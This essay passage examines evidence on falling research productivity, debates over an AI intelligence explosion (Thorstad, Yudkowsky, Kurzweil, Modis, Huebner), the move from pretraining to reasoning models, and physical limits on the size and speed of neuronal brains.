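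To check whether firms were simply patenting smaller ideas, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk reports that in the 2025 version of their paper, firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977, but the average patent's effect on a firm's share price had fallen. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas because less productive firms hold on to their customers.

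Patents are an imperfect measure too. A firm can split one invention into several patents, or file more of them to protect itself in court. The test for breakthroughs measures whether later inventors used similar language, but not how much better a product became. The market explanation also works less well for chips than for the whole economy, because a chip's density does not depend on who sells the most chips.

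*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In US manufacturing, the effect of a firm's R&D on its productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. The paper's analysis suggests that the results of R&D also became obsolete faster as competition between firms' technologies increased. Firms may therefore be spending more on R&D partly to keep up with one another.

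If these critics are right, the economy-wide decline of 5 percent a year exaggerates how much harder research has become. A developer whose AI improves itself needs technical improvements, whether or not they raise its market share. The figures for chips are therefore a better guide than those for the economy, although chips are only one technology.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), before most of this evidence was available. They described a "complexity brake" on science. As scientists study a natural system more closely, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so understanding does not keep accelerating. They thought the brain was a clear example. They expected human-level AI to require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and the brake to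 slow progress towards that understanding.

Kurzweil replied the same year in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that Allen had overestimated the brain's complexity, because the genome contains far too little information to specify every connection separately. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so the brain's design must repeat the same patterns many times. Kurzweil also disputed Allen's claim that software improves slowly, citing algorithms that had become much faster.

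Kurzweil argues that the genome limits how much inherited information the brain's design contains. That design could still be hard to discover, since even a short computer program can be very difficult to work out from its behaviour. The genome also leaves out everything a brain learns. Since 2011, however, developers have built capable AI systems without a detailed theory of the brain. So Allen's complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it has held back AI less than he expected.

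### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad uses falling research productivity as a reason to doubt that machines could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Besides Moore's law, he cites drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration, which fell from more than forty per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He sees no reason why AI should be an exception, and he argues that even a small decline would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

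He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He concedes only that AI systems should be good at handling large stocks of knowledge. Machines can copy what other machines have learned, so the burden of knowledge should be much lighter for them than for people. Duplication could fall or rise, since copies of one program might coordinate well or might all try the same ideas.

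Thorstad is right that the problems would still get harder, and he notes that several models of explosive growth already assume this. But the abilities of the AI systems doing the research would also compound, and he does not show that difficulty would grow faster than those abilities. Suppose AI systems become a hundred times better at research, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If difficulty rises as slowly as it did for chips, the same percentage gain takes only about 2.4 times as much work as it did at the start, which is far less than the hundredfold increase in ability. If difficulty rises as fast as it did in the whole economy, where b is about 3, the gain takes a million times as much work, and progress slows sharply.

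Moore's law only partly supports Thorstad's argument. It is strong evidence that research gets harder, but the difficulty rose much more slowly than the technology improved. Crops and the whole economy fit his argument better, although, unlike AI, crops can't help with the research that improves them. The difficulty of AI research therefore needs to be measured separately.

### Fixed minds and improving minds

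All these figures come from human researchers, whose brains have barely changed over the period. Yudkowsky (2013) replies in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people have gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers but have never been able to use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms their neurons carry out. He argues that an AI could reinvest its gains in all three ways, so he expects it to grow far faster than human knowledge has.

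Yudkowsky gives this as the argument for an "intelligence explosion", one of three positions he compares. On the opposite side is an "intelligence fizzle". There, the easy discoveries run out quickly, and the return on an amount of work w is only the logarithm of w. If an AI reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the results are:

6.908, 6.915, 6.915 ...

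If returns diminish sharply, using gains in intelligence to look for further improvements adds almost nothing. Even a copy of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would do less interesting work than the original because others have already made the easy discoveries, and millions of copies would achieve only slightly more than one.

The fixed-mind reply is a good reason not to project the human record directly onto machines. Bloom and colleagues' finding that a field needs 18 times the effort is a measure of how hard its problems have become for people. We can't tell from their figures how many of those problems a better mind would find easy. A more intelligent engineer, for instance, might not need to try designs at random and might skip most of the failures.

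But the reply does not show that better minds would improve faster than the problems get harder. The human record also supports Yudkowsky less than the word "fixed" suggests. Chip engineers in 2014 had vastly better computers and design software than those in 1971, yet research productivity fell. It would presumably have fallen further without those tools. Better tools are not the same as better minds, but they did let engineers use some of their gains to improve their own ability to do research.

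A single improvement in researchers' productivity would not keep progress from slowing either; their productivity would have to keep improving. Suppose researchers in every field suddenly became ten times more productive. At first, progress would be ten times faster. Based on historical figures, it would fall back to its old rate after about 17 more doublings of chip density, but after only about one doubling of productivity in the whole economy.

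Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that improvements to a mind continue to bring benefits. He notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each substantial gain in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns natural selection acting on brains, and neither is much like an AI system that redesigns itself.

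## Whether new technologies arrive before old ones run out

Research tends to get harder within one field, but a new technology can open up new, easier problems. Kurzweil (2001) builds on this possibility in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He describes a paradigm as a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking transistors to make computers more powerful. He argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve and that another takes over when it nears its limit, so overall growth stays exponential.

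His main example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000, after inflation, of 49 well-known calculators and computers, and found five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that tabulated the 1890 US census
- electrical relays, in codebreaking machines of the Second World War
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952
- separate transistors, in the machines behind the first space launches
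- integrated circuits, from about 1958

Moore's law covers only the last of these paradigms. Growth sped up as the paradigms changed. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil attributes the pattern to feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, and success attracts more money. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to what engineers know, and their knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This is the growth equation with p = 1, so growth is exponential. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising. But paradigms in the model never flatten and successors can't come late, so the model doesn't explain why successors have arrived on time in the past.

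Kurzweil predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the actual figure, on Kurzweil's data, was about a hundred times lower. Growth stayed exponential, but its rate did not keep rising. His formula implied about 21 doublings between 2001 and 2023. If it was accurate in 2001, only 14 or 15 took place, or one every 18 months.

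### How a late successor causes a plateau

A new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. Suppose an old technology has flattened at 100, and its successor starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The successor needs 6.6 doublings to catch up, which take about 13 years. If work on it starts only when the old technology flattens, the best technology available every two years is:

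100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 128, 256 ...

Buyers would see 13 years without progress and then a sudden recovery, although the successor had improved at a steady rate throughout. To prevent a plateau, engineers would have to start work on the successor 13 years before the old technology stopped improving. If they started eight years before, the plateau would last five years.

A new technology needs a head start equal to its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings that separate it from the old one. At one doubling every two years, a thousandfold gap, or about ten doublings, would take 20 years to close. Someone therefore has to pay for the new technology while it is still much worse than its rival.

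Makers of hearing aids were early buyers of the transistor because they cared about small size and low power. Kurzweil recalled in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that engineers had meanwhile been shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and it had about 12 years to catch up with vacuum tubes before IBM delivered its first large transistor computer, the 7090, in 1959.

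### Chips after Dennard scaling

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors were so useful. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by 30 percent, it switches about 40 percent faster, uses half the power and takes up half the area. Twice as many transistors then fit on a chip of the same size, and the chip gets no hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because at lower voltages too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same reduction in size and increase in speed would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre.

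A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. The clock speed of Intel's fastest chips rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, from 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz, but reached only about 6 gigahertz over the next twenty years. As this growth slowed, chip designers turned to parallel processing and put several processors on each chip. Programmers also moved suitable work to graphics chips, which carry out thousands of operations at once.

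When clock speeds levelled off, parallel chips arrived in time to keep some programs getting faster, but not others. Neural networks gain a great deal from extra processors because they consist largely of multiplications that can run at the same time, while a program that must do its steps in order gains little. Kurzweil's measure, calculations per second per dollar, counts all the calculations done in parallel, so the plateau in clock speeds hardly shows up in it.

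Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm. By 2026 both predictions had come partly true. Manufacturers still shrink transistors, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025. But TSMC advertises only about 15 percent more density than in its previous process, whereas a traditional step of Moore's law doubled density. Memory makers stack more than 200 layers of storage cells on a chip, but processing circuits are still mostly flat.

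Growth in the number of transistors in the largest products has slowed less than growth in density. Doubling every two years from the 2,300 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 would give about 220 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced that year, has 208 billion. Nvidia reached this number by joining two very large chips in one package, so part of the growth came from using more silicon and more power.

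### Airliners and nuclear power

The record outside computing is less regular. The propeller-driven DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at a little over 300 kilometres per hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, flew at more than 2,100. Airlines retired it in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, so passengers in 2026 travel at about the speed of the 707.

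Airliner speed has reached an economic limit rather than a physical one. Concorde flew faster than sound, but it burned a lot of fuel for about a hundred passengers, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) distinguishes these two kinds of limit. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Atlantic to the Pacific, but it would not be worth the cost. The limit on airliner speed could move if supersonic flight became cheap enough.

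Nuclear power arrived but did not become the world's main energy source. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) charts how energy sources replaced one another. Coal became the world's main source around 1870, and oil overtook it in the middle of the twentieth century. Nuclear power passed 1 percent of world energy in the mid-1970s and at first grew faster than any earlier source, but its expansion slowed as opposition grew. Its share of world electricity peaked at about 17 percent in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9 percent.

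Modis interprets the slowdown as society correcting a growth rate that was too high. He also argues that an energy source's early growth largely determines its later course. His own chart is a problem for this view, because coal kept its share over the next twenty years instead of declining as the model projected.

### Which series to count

In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil called population, nuclear power and economic output irrelevant because they are not information technologies. He restricted the law to basic measures of information technology, such as the cost of computing, whereas his 2001 essay had applied it to all technology. Airliners and nuclear power therefore count against only the 2001 version.

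The restriction makes sense because computers help engineers design better computers, and airliners give little help of this kind. However, the narrower law has less evidence behind it, because five computing paradigms include only four transitions, all in the same industry.

Choosing technologies after seeing how they turned out can make such a record look more impressive than it is. Suppose a successor arrives on time in half of all cases, by chance. Any given technology then has a 1 in 16 chance of four timely successions in a row, but among 20 unrelated technologies, there is about a 73 percent chance that at least one will have such a run. A fair test would choose the technologies before looking at their outcomes. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost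 of computing. Drexler said that some had grown exponentially and some had not.

Faster algorithms, which Kurzweil had cited against Allen, can also sustain progress when hardware does not. In his reply to Modis, he describes a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to the speedup, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This is only one problem, however, and other software may have improved much less.

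### Modis's logistic curves

Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but argues that together they form a larger S-curve. The smaller curves get bigger and longer until the middle of the larger one, then smaller and shorter. He estimates, for example, that when product life cycles have shrunk to 30 percent of their greatest length, the technology has reached 87 percent of its ceiling.

Kurzweil treats shorter intervals between paradigms as a sign of acceleration. Modis's theory also predicts shorter intervals, so the intervals alone can't show which theory is right. The size of each step is more informative, because Modis expects the steps to get smaller too. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a final limit to computing, but he thinks it is still a trillionfold or more away.

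To estimate how near a ceiling is, Modis fits logistic curves to data. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, an exponential that matched it at the start is above it by:

f/(1 − f)

When a logistic curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is 15 percent higher, a gap Modis considers large enough to notice. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore have room to grow at least sevenfold.

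The trend could have far more growth left, because a trend at a millionth of its ceiling also looks exponential. Modis gets an upper bound by assuming that a trend below roughly 10 percent of its final level cannot seriously affect society. From this and a few historical examples, he concludes that a trend already seriously affecting society can still grow at most about fourteenfold. The assumption is doubtful for computing, which had already changed society when chips were thousands of times less powerful than they are today.

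Some of his forecasts have since failed. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before it levelled off. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors that year and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise. He also expected internet use to level off at 72 percent of Americans, but about nine in ten were online by the early 2020s. He did allow for later waves of growth in poorer countries.

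Fitted ceilings can also depend heavily on the period studied. Modis's fit to world population since 1900 flattens during this century, while his fit to data from the year 0 to 2000 reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. He acknowledges large uncertainty in the second estimate. Both forecasts could be right if another wave of growth followed, but neither fit can show whether one will.

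The best logistic fit to a set of data is also never worse than the best exponential fit, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling. For US economic output, Modis reports an error score of 1,112 for the logistic and 3,250 for the exponential. This difference is good evidence that percentage growth had slowed, but much weaker evidence for a particular ceiling.

Modis also applied his method to history as a whole, fitting a curve to the gaps between 28 milestones he had compiled, from the Big Bang to the internet. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he put the fastest rate of change at around 1990. Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, whereas his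 logistic curve puts the next one at around 2033. But the result depends on what counts as a milestone, and someone else might include the 2012 breakthroughs in deep learning and gene editing.

### Huebner's count of innovations

Huebner, a physicist at a US naval research centre, looked for a limit to technology as a whole. He took 7,198 important events since 1453 from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's count by world population. This rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. He used a modified bell curve to estimate that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

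Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. Multiplying his curve by population again gives roughly 20 innovations a year in 1873, 40 around 1980 and 36 in 2000, so the yearly total kept rising for about a century after the supposed peak in the per-person rate. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the share of the world's people who produce innovations was declining, which would lower Huebner's rate even if each innovator remained as productive as before.

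The figure of 85 percent also depends on the bell curve. The area under such a curve is finite, so the formula guarantees a limit whatever the data. Huebner's data could show that the curve fits the past, but not that innovation will continue to follow it.

Kurzweil objected that the list of events Huebner used was arbitrary. John Smart, who studied accelerating change, thought that many innovations had become hard to see because they took place inside computers. Huebner answered that an innovation too obscure for historians to notice was probably minor. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley later found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from another history of human achievement. The decline Huebner found is therefore less likely to be due to the quirks of one list, but historians may all favour older events whose importance is already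 clear.

Huebner's second series, US patents per resident, does not depend on historians' judgement. It peaked around 1915 and had halved by 1985, but Reason (2005) noted that it had recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. By 2019, US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people a year, compared with fewer than 400 at the 1915 peak. The series no longer looks like a bell curve, although changes in law and business strategy affect patent counts.

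Huebner suggested that his data might instead mean innovation was approaching a limit of the human brain, not of technology. In that case artificial intelligence or better brains could reverse the decline. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because people produced nearly all the innovations on his list.

### The slowdown hypothesis

In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti propose a "slowdown hypothesis" for AI. They argue that each advance in understanding intelligence reveals further abilities that a machine would need. Vision researchers, for example, began with how brain cells detect the orientation of edges, then moved on to separate models of motion, colour, shape, attention and faces.

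Plebe and Perconti express this as a distance D between an artificial system and a fully intelligent one:

D = sum of (1 − b) over all known abilities

Here b is the machine's performance on an ability, from 0 to 1. In one example, the gap on each ability shrinks by about 4 percent a year, while the number of known abilities grows by 20 percent every five years. D keeps growing, even though average performance settles at roughly 0.5. In a version where later abilities matter less and appear less often, D stays roughly level for a century.

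D can therefore rise while machines improve at everything they do, because researchers have learned more about what intelligence involves. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that D is not an absolute measure. Their model also treats progress on each ability separately, although they note that one new method may replace several older lines of research.

This is largely what happened. In 2012, the year the chapter appeared, a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Similar methods soon replaced specialised techniques across vision and language. New problems kept appearing in AI, but a general method solved many of them together. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster algorithms for multiplying certain matrices, although Plebe and Perconti had also written that no artificial system could design new algorithms.

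### From pretraining to reasoning models

Deep learning provides a more recent test of whether new methods arrive before old ones run out. For several years, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. By late 2024, news outlets were reporting smaller gains than expected from larger models. In December of that year, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining in its familiar form would end because there is only one internet to learn from.

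A successor was already available. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a difficult US mathematics exam, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In mathematics, at least, the new approach renewed progress with little or no plateau.

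Reinforcement learning could take over from pretraining partly because developers apply it to models that have already been pretrained, so it starts near the level pretraining has reached. It therefore depends on pretraining more than the transistor depended on the vacuum tube. If pretrained models stopped improving, reinforcement learning would have to provide all further gains from the same starting point.

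Ord and others argue that these gains take a lot of computation. During pretraining, a model can learn from every word it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 words on a mathematics problem and then learn only whether the final answer was right. That result carries at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

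Some of the early gains also added little to the total computing power used in training, because reinforcement learning started as a small share of it. That cannot last as the share grows. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of the computing power used in training, ten times as much of it raises the total by only 9 percent. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers also pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for pretraining only once.

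Developers can reduce the computing power that reasoning models need to reach a given result, for instance by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. But if each further gain takes many times more computing power, and efficiency improves more slowly than that, progress from reasoning models will slow down too, and developers will need another new technology.

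## Physical limits on a brain made of neurons

Computer engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, but every animal brain still uses neurons to carry its signals. The physical limits of neurons may therefore set a ceiling on how intelligent a brain can become. The telecommunications researchers Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick concluded in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995) that people are already at or near that ceiling. The neuroscientist Hofman reached a similar view by different reasoning in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014).

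A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. It receives them on short branches called dendrites and sends them, as brief pulses, along a thin fibre called an axon. The axon ends at a synapse, a junction where the pulse usually releases chemicals that affect the next neuron. Many longer axons have a fatty insulating coat called myelin, which speeds up the pulse.

Brain tissue consists of grey matter and white matter. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and short local axons, and most of the processing happens there. White matter consists mainly of myelinated axons that link distant regions. The cortex is the folded outer layer of grey matter. Together with the white matter beneath it, it makes up about 80 percent of the human brain.

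### Wiring grows faster than the brain

In a network where every unit has its own line to every other, 10 units need 90 lines and 100 units need 9,900. No large brain is close to fully connected. Hofman treats the human cortex as a set of small columns of neurons, called modules, and estimates that each connects to about a thousand others. A signal can then get from any module to any other in about two steps.

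Even with this economy, wiring takes up a growing share of larger brains. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman finds that grey matter scales with brain volume to the power of 0.985, and white matter to the power of 1.241. When brain volume doubles, grey matter also roughly doubles, but white matter becomes 2.36 times as large. White matter makes up 9 percent of the brain of a pygmy marmoset, a very small monkey, and about 35 percent of a human brain of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Hofman's model predicts that it would make up about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

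Larger brains also have more specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* quotes the neurobiologist Mark Changizi, who thinks this specialisation is mainly a way to cope with the wiring problem and does not show that larger brains are more intelligent.

### Longer axons and thicker axons

Signals travel at about 1 metre per second in the unmyelinated axons of grey matter and about 10 metres per second in small myelinated ones. A signal therefore takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres without myelin and about 10 milliseconds with it. If a brain doubles in width and nothing else changes, signals take twice as long to cross it.

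Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space. In an unmyelinated axon, speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the diameter makes signals about 41 percent faster. It also quadruples the axon's volume and, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, doubles its energy use. Myelin improves this tradeoff because speed then rises roughly in proportion to diameter, but volume still rises with the square of the diameter.

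Thicker axons also push everything else apart. If the axons joining the two halves of the brain thickened enough to keep signal delays from growing in a larger brain, they would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear. Axons are thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to make up for the extra distance.

### Noise in thin axons

Thinner axons would save space and energy and let neurons sit closer together, but they would also send false signals. A pulse moves along an axon by opening ion channels, which are protein valves in the cell membrane. Charged atoms flow through the open channels and change the voltage, which opens the next channels.

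Random thermal motion also opens and closes these channels. In a thick axon, one accidental opening makes little difference, because it takes many open channels to start a pulse. A very thin axon has few channels, and each has a larger effect on the voltage, so one accidental opening can set off a false pulse (Castelvecchi, *Faster, Smaller, Better*). Channels that were harder to open would open by accident less often, but the neuron would have to spend more energy to open them.

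Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre). *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in the Harvard database BioNumbers, quotes a 2005 study by Laughlin and two colleagues that gives the "critical diameters" at which false pulses begin to appear as 150 nanometres for one kind of mammalian axon and 200 for a squid axon. Laughlin's research papers put the absolute limit on axon diameter below this range.

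Faisal and Laughlin (2007) later ran simulations in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* and found about one false pulse per second in a squid-type axon 200 nanometres wide. Communication broke down only at 80 to 100 nanometres. Noise therefore starts to matter at about 150 to 200 nanometres, and axons become unusable at roughly half that width.

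The average local axon of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, is about 300 nanometres wide. It could lose a third to a half of its width before reaching the critical range, and about two thirds before communication broke down.

However, thin axons lose information well before that. In the 200-nanometre axon, each pulse carried about 3.5 bits of information at the start but 2.6 bits after two millimetres, mostly because its timing had become less exact. These figures come from computer models, since recording from such thin axons is difficult.

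Shrinking the rest of the neuron causes similar problems. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated cell compartments less than 5 micrometres wide produced more than ten false pulses a second. They also seemed too small to hold enough mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy.

### The energy and heat budget

The brain accounts for about 2 percent of an adult's weight and about 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. Cochrane and colleagues assume it gives off 50 watts of heat. That is probably too high, because a resting adult's whole body uses about 80 to 100 watts. Hofman gives 15 watts, and *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 9.6 watts, calculated from the rate at which the brain consumes glucose.

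This budget limits how often neurons can fire. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that an average of more than 3.1 pulses per second per neuron would take more energy than the brain normally uses. A neuron can briefly fire much faster, but only about 1 percent of neurons can be active at once. Hofman cites another estimate that allows an average of about 7 pulses per second.

Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *The metabolic costs of cognition* and found that demanding mental tasks use only about 5 percent more energy than rest. For a 15-watt brain, that is less than one extra watt. The remaining energy goes to activity that continues all the time and to keeping the cells alive and ready to fire. In white matter, 82 percent of the energy goes to this upkeep, so long connections use energy even when they carry no signals.

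Communication in the brain seems to use far more energy than computation. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that the cortex spends about 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts on long-distance communication. If this is right, halving the energy used for computation would save only 0.05 watts, while halving the energy used for communication would save 1.75 watts. More efficient computation would therefore free little energy for a larger brain. Wiring would also take up an even greater share of a larger brain's volume.

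The exact ratio is uncertain. A year earlier, Levy and Calvert had estimated in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020) that computation uses 0.2 watts and communication just over 20 times as much. Their result also depends on what they count as computation and what they count as communication. Jamadar and colleagues use a more conventional breakdown, in which synapses use 49 percent of the energy in grey matter and pulses use 9 percent.

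The usual way to measure the energy a pulse uses is to count the sodium ions that enter the axon. Ju, Hines and Yu (2016), in *Cable energy function of cortical axons*, found that this method underestimates the energy by 20 to 70 percent. Communication clearly uses a lot of energy, but the figure of 35 could change with more accurate measurements.

Sending pulses takes a lot of energy, so a neuron can save energy by doing more processing before it sends one. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes using this method in artificial networks, with units that are modelled on dendrites and process their inputs locally.

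Nearly all the energy the brain uses becomes heat, and blood carries most of it away. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) puts the total length of the brain's tiny blood vessels at about 400 miles. Cochrane and colleagues modelled these vessels as a branching tree to find out whether cooling would limit a larger brain.

Blood pressure turned out to be sufficient. Each further level of branching adds about 63 percent as much resistance as the one before, so the total pressure needed approaches a limit, as in Walsh's halving series. That limit is about 7.2 kilopascals, and the heart supplies about 13.

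The vessels take up more and more space, however. Their share of the brain doubles each time its diameter doubles:

7, 14, 29, 57 percent ...

After three doublings in width, vessels would fill more than half of the brain, but the brain would have 512 times its present volume. Cochrane and colleagues conclude that heat alone would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present width. Their figure of 50 watts hardly affects this result, because they scale up the vessels that the brain already has.

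Energy supply is not a firm limit either. A second brain's worth of tissue, running at 15 watts, would need about 310 extra kilocalories a day. Most people could easily eat that much more now, though food was less reliable for much of human evolution.

### What thicker axons and more connections would gain

Cochrane and colleagues find that the tighter limits are on speed. They treat the brain as a control system that compares each incoming signal with everything in its memory, and they consider it more intelligent the faster it can do this.

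In one calculation, they suppose that the number of neurons stays fixed and that all the axons get thicker until the brain has four times its present volume. They take this to double the speed of signals. But the brain also becomes wider by the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, so signals have further to go:

2 / 1.59 = 1.26

The brain would therefore respond about 26 percent faster, which the paper rounds to 25 percent. Extra blood vessels reduce the gain to 15 percent. At eight times the volume, response speed falls by 12 percent because vessels take up so much of the space.

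Even 26 percent is an overestimate, because axons in a wider brain must be longer as well as thicker, which makes the brain wider still. If all the axons became twice as thick and their length grew in proportion to the brain's width, the brain's volume would grow eightfold and every distance would double. Signals would travel twice as fast over twice the distance, so they would take just as long to arrive.

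The calculation also assumes that the axons are myelinated. Without myelin, doubling an axon's width would raise signal speed by only 41 percent, while distances would still grow by at least 59 percent, so the brain would become slower.

But a brain can thicken only some of its axons. Suppose the most important routes take up 5 percent of its volume, and only these grow to four times their volume. The whole brain then grows by 15 percent and becomes about 5 percent wider. Signals on the important routes arrive in just over half the time, while all the others take about 5 percent longer. Real brains do mix fast and slow axons. The fastest carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, according to research that Hofman cites.

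Direct routes between brain regions also seem to matter a great deal for intelligence. In a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel and described in Scientific American, people whose brain regions communicated through fewer intermediate regions tended to have higher IQs. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a brain might gain more from a few better connections than from a general increase in speed.

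Cochrane and colleagues also asked how many connections each element of a brain should have. With more connections, a signal reaches its destination in fewer steps, and each step saves about 2 milliseconds at a synapse. But connections take up space, and a larger brain takes longer to cross. For a brain with 10^15 synapses, the number of steps is:

steps = log(10^15) / log(connections per element)

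They compare three cases:

| Connections per element | Steps | Brain diameter | Time at synapses | Time in axons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000, as in a human brain | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Connected to everything | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The diameters are rough. The fully connected brain would be more than 400 metres across under the paper's own rule that a brain's width grows with the cube root of the number of connections. Both extremes are much slower than the human brain whichever figure is used.

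Between the extremes, the number of connections matters surprisingly little. Applying the same rules to brains with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 connections per element gives these total response times, in milliseconds:

17, 15, 18, 28

In a model by Cochrane and colleagues, changing the number of connections per neuron from 100 to 10,000 makes almost no difference to performance. The same is true when they also vary how fast axons carry signals. They call this a broad performance plateau, meaning a range of designs that work about equally well, not a period of slow growth. The best design in their model has about twice the volume of a human brain.

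The paper gives two inconsistent estimates of how close people are to this optimum. The first puts the human brain 20 to 30 percent below it, so the best brain would perform 25 to 43 percent better. The second, in the conclusion, puts people within 10 to 20 percent of the absolute maximum, which leaves room for an improvement of only 11 to 25 percent. The second estimate may allow for the physical problems of a larger brain, such as injury from sudden movement, but the paper does not say so. It also repeats the discredited claim that people use less than 10 percent of their mental capacity.

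Both figures put the possible improvement below 50 percent, so Cochrane and colleagues expect little from drugs or genetic engineering. However, their calculation of the 26 percent gain leaves out the option of using the extra volume for more neurons.

If axons stayed as thin as they are and lengthened with the brain, and each neuron kept the same number of connections, a brain of four times the volume could hold about 2.5 times as many neurons. Signals would take 1.59 times as long to cross it, but it could still search about 59 percent more memory in the same time. The paper's definition of intelligence depends on how much memory a brain can search per unit of time, so this should count as a larger gain than thicker axons provide, although blood vessels would reduce it too.

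### How large a primate brain could get

Hofman's estimates come from the shape of the brain rather than the speed of its signals. In one of them, a mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have a cortex with an area of about 480 square centimetres. The human cortex has about 2,000 and fits inside the skull because it is folded.

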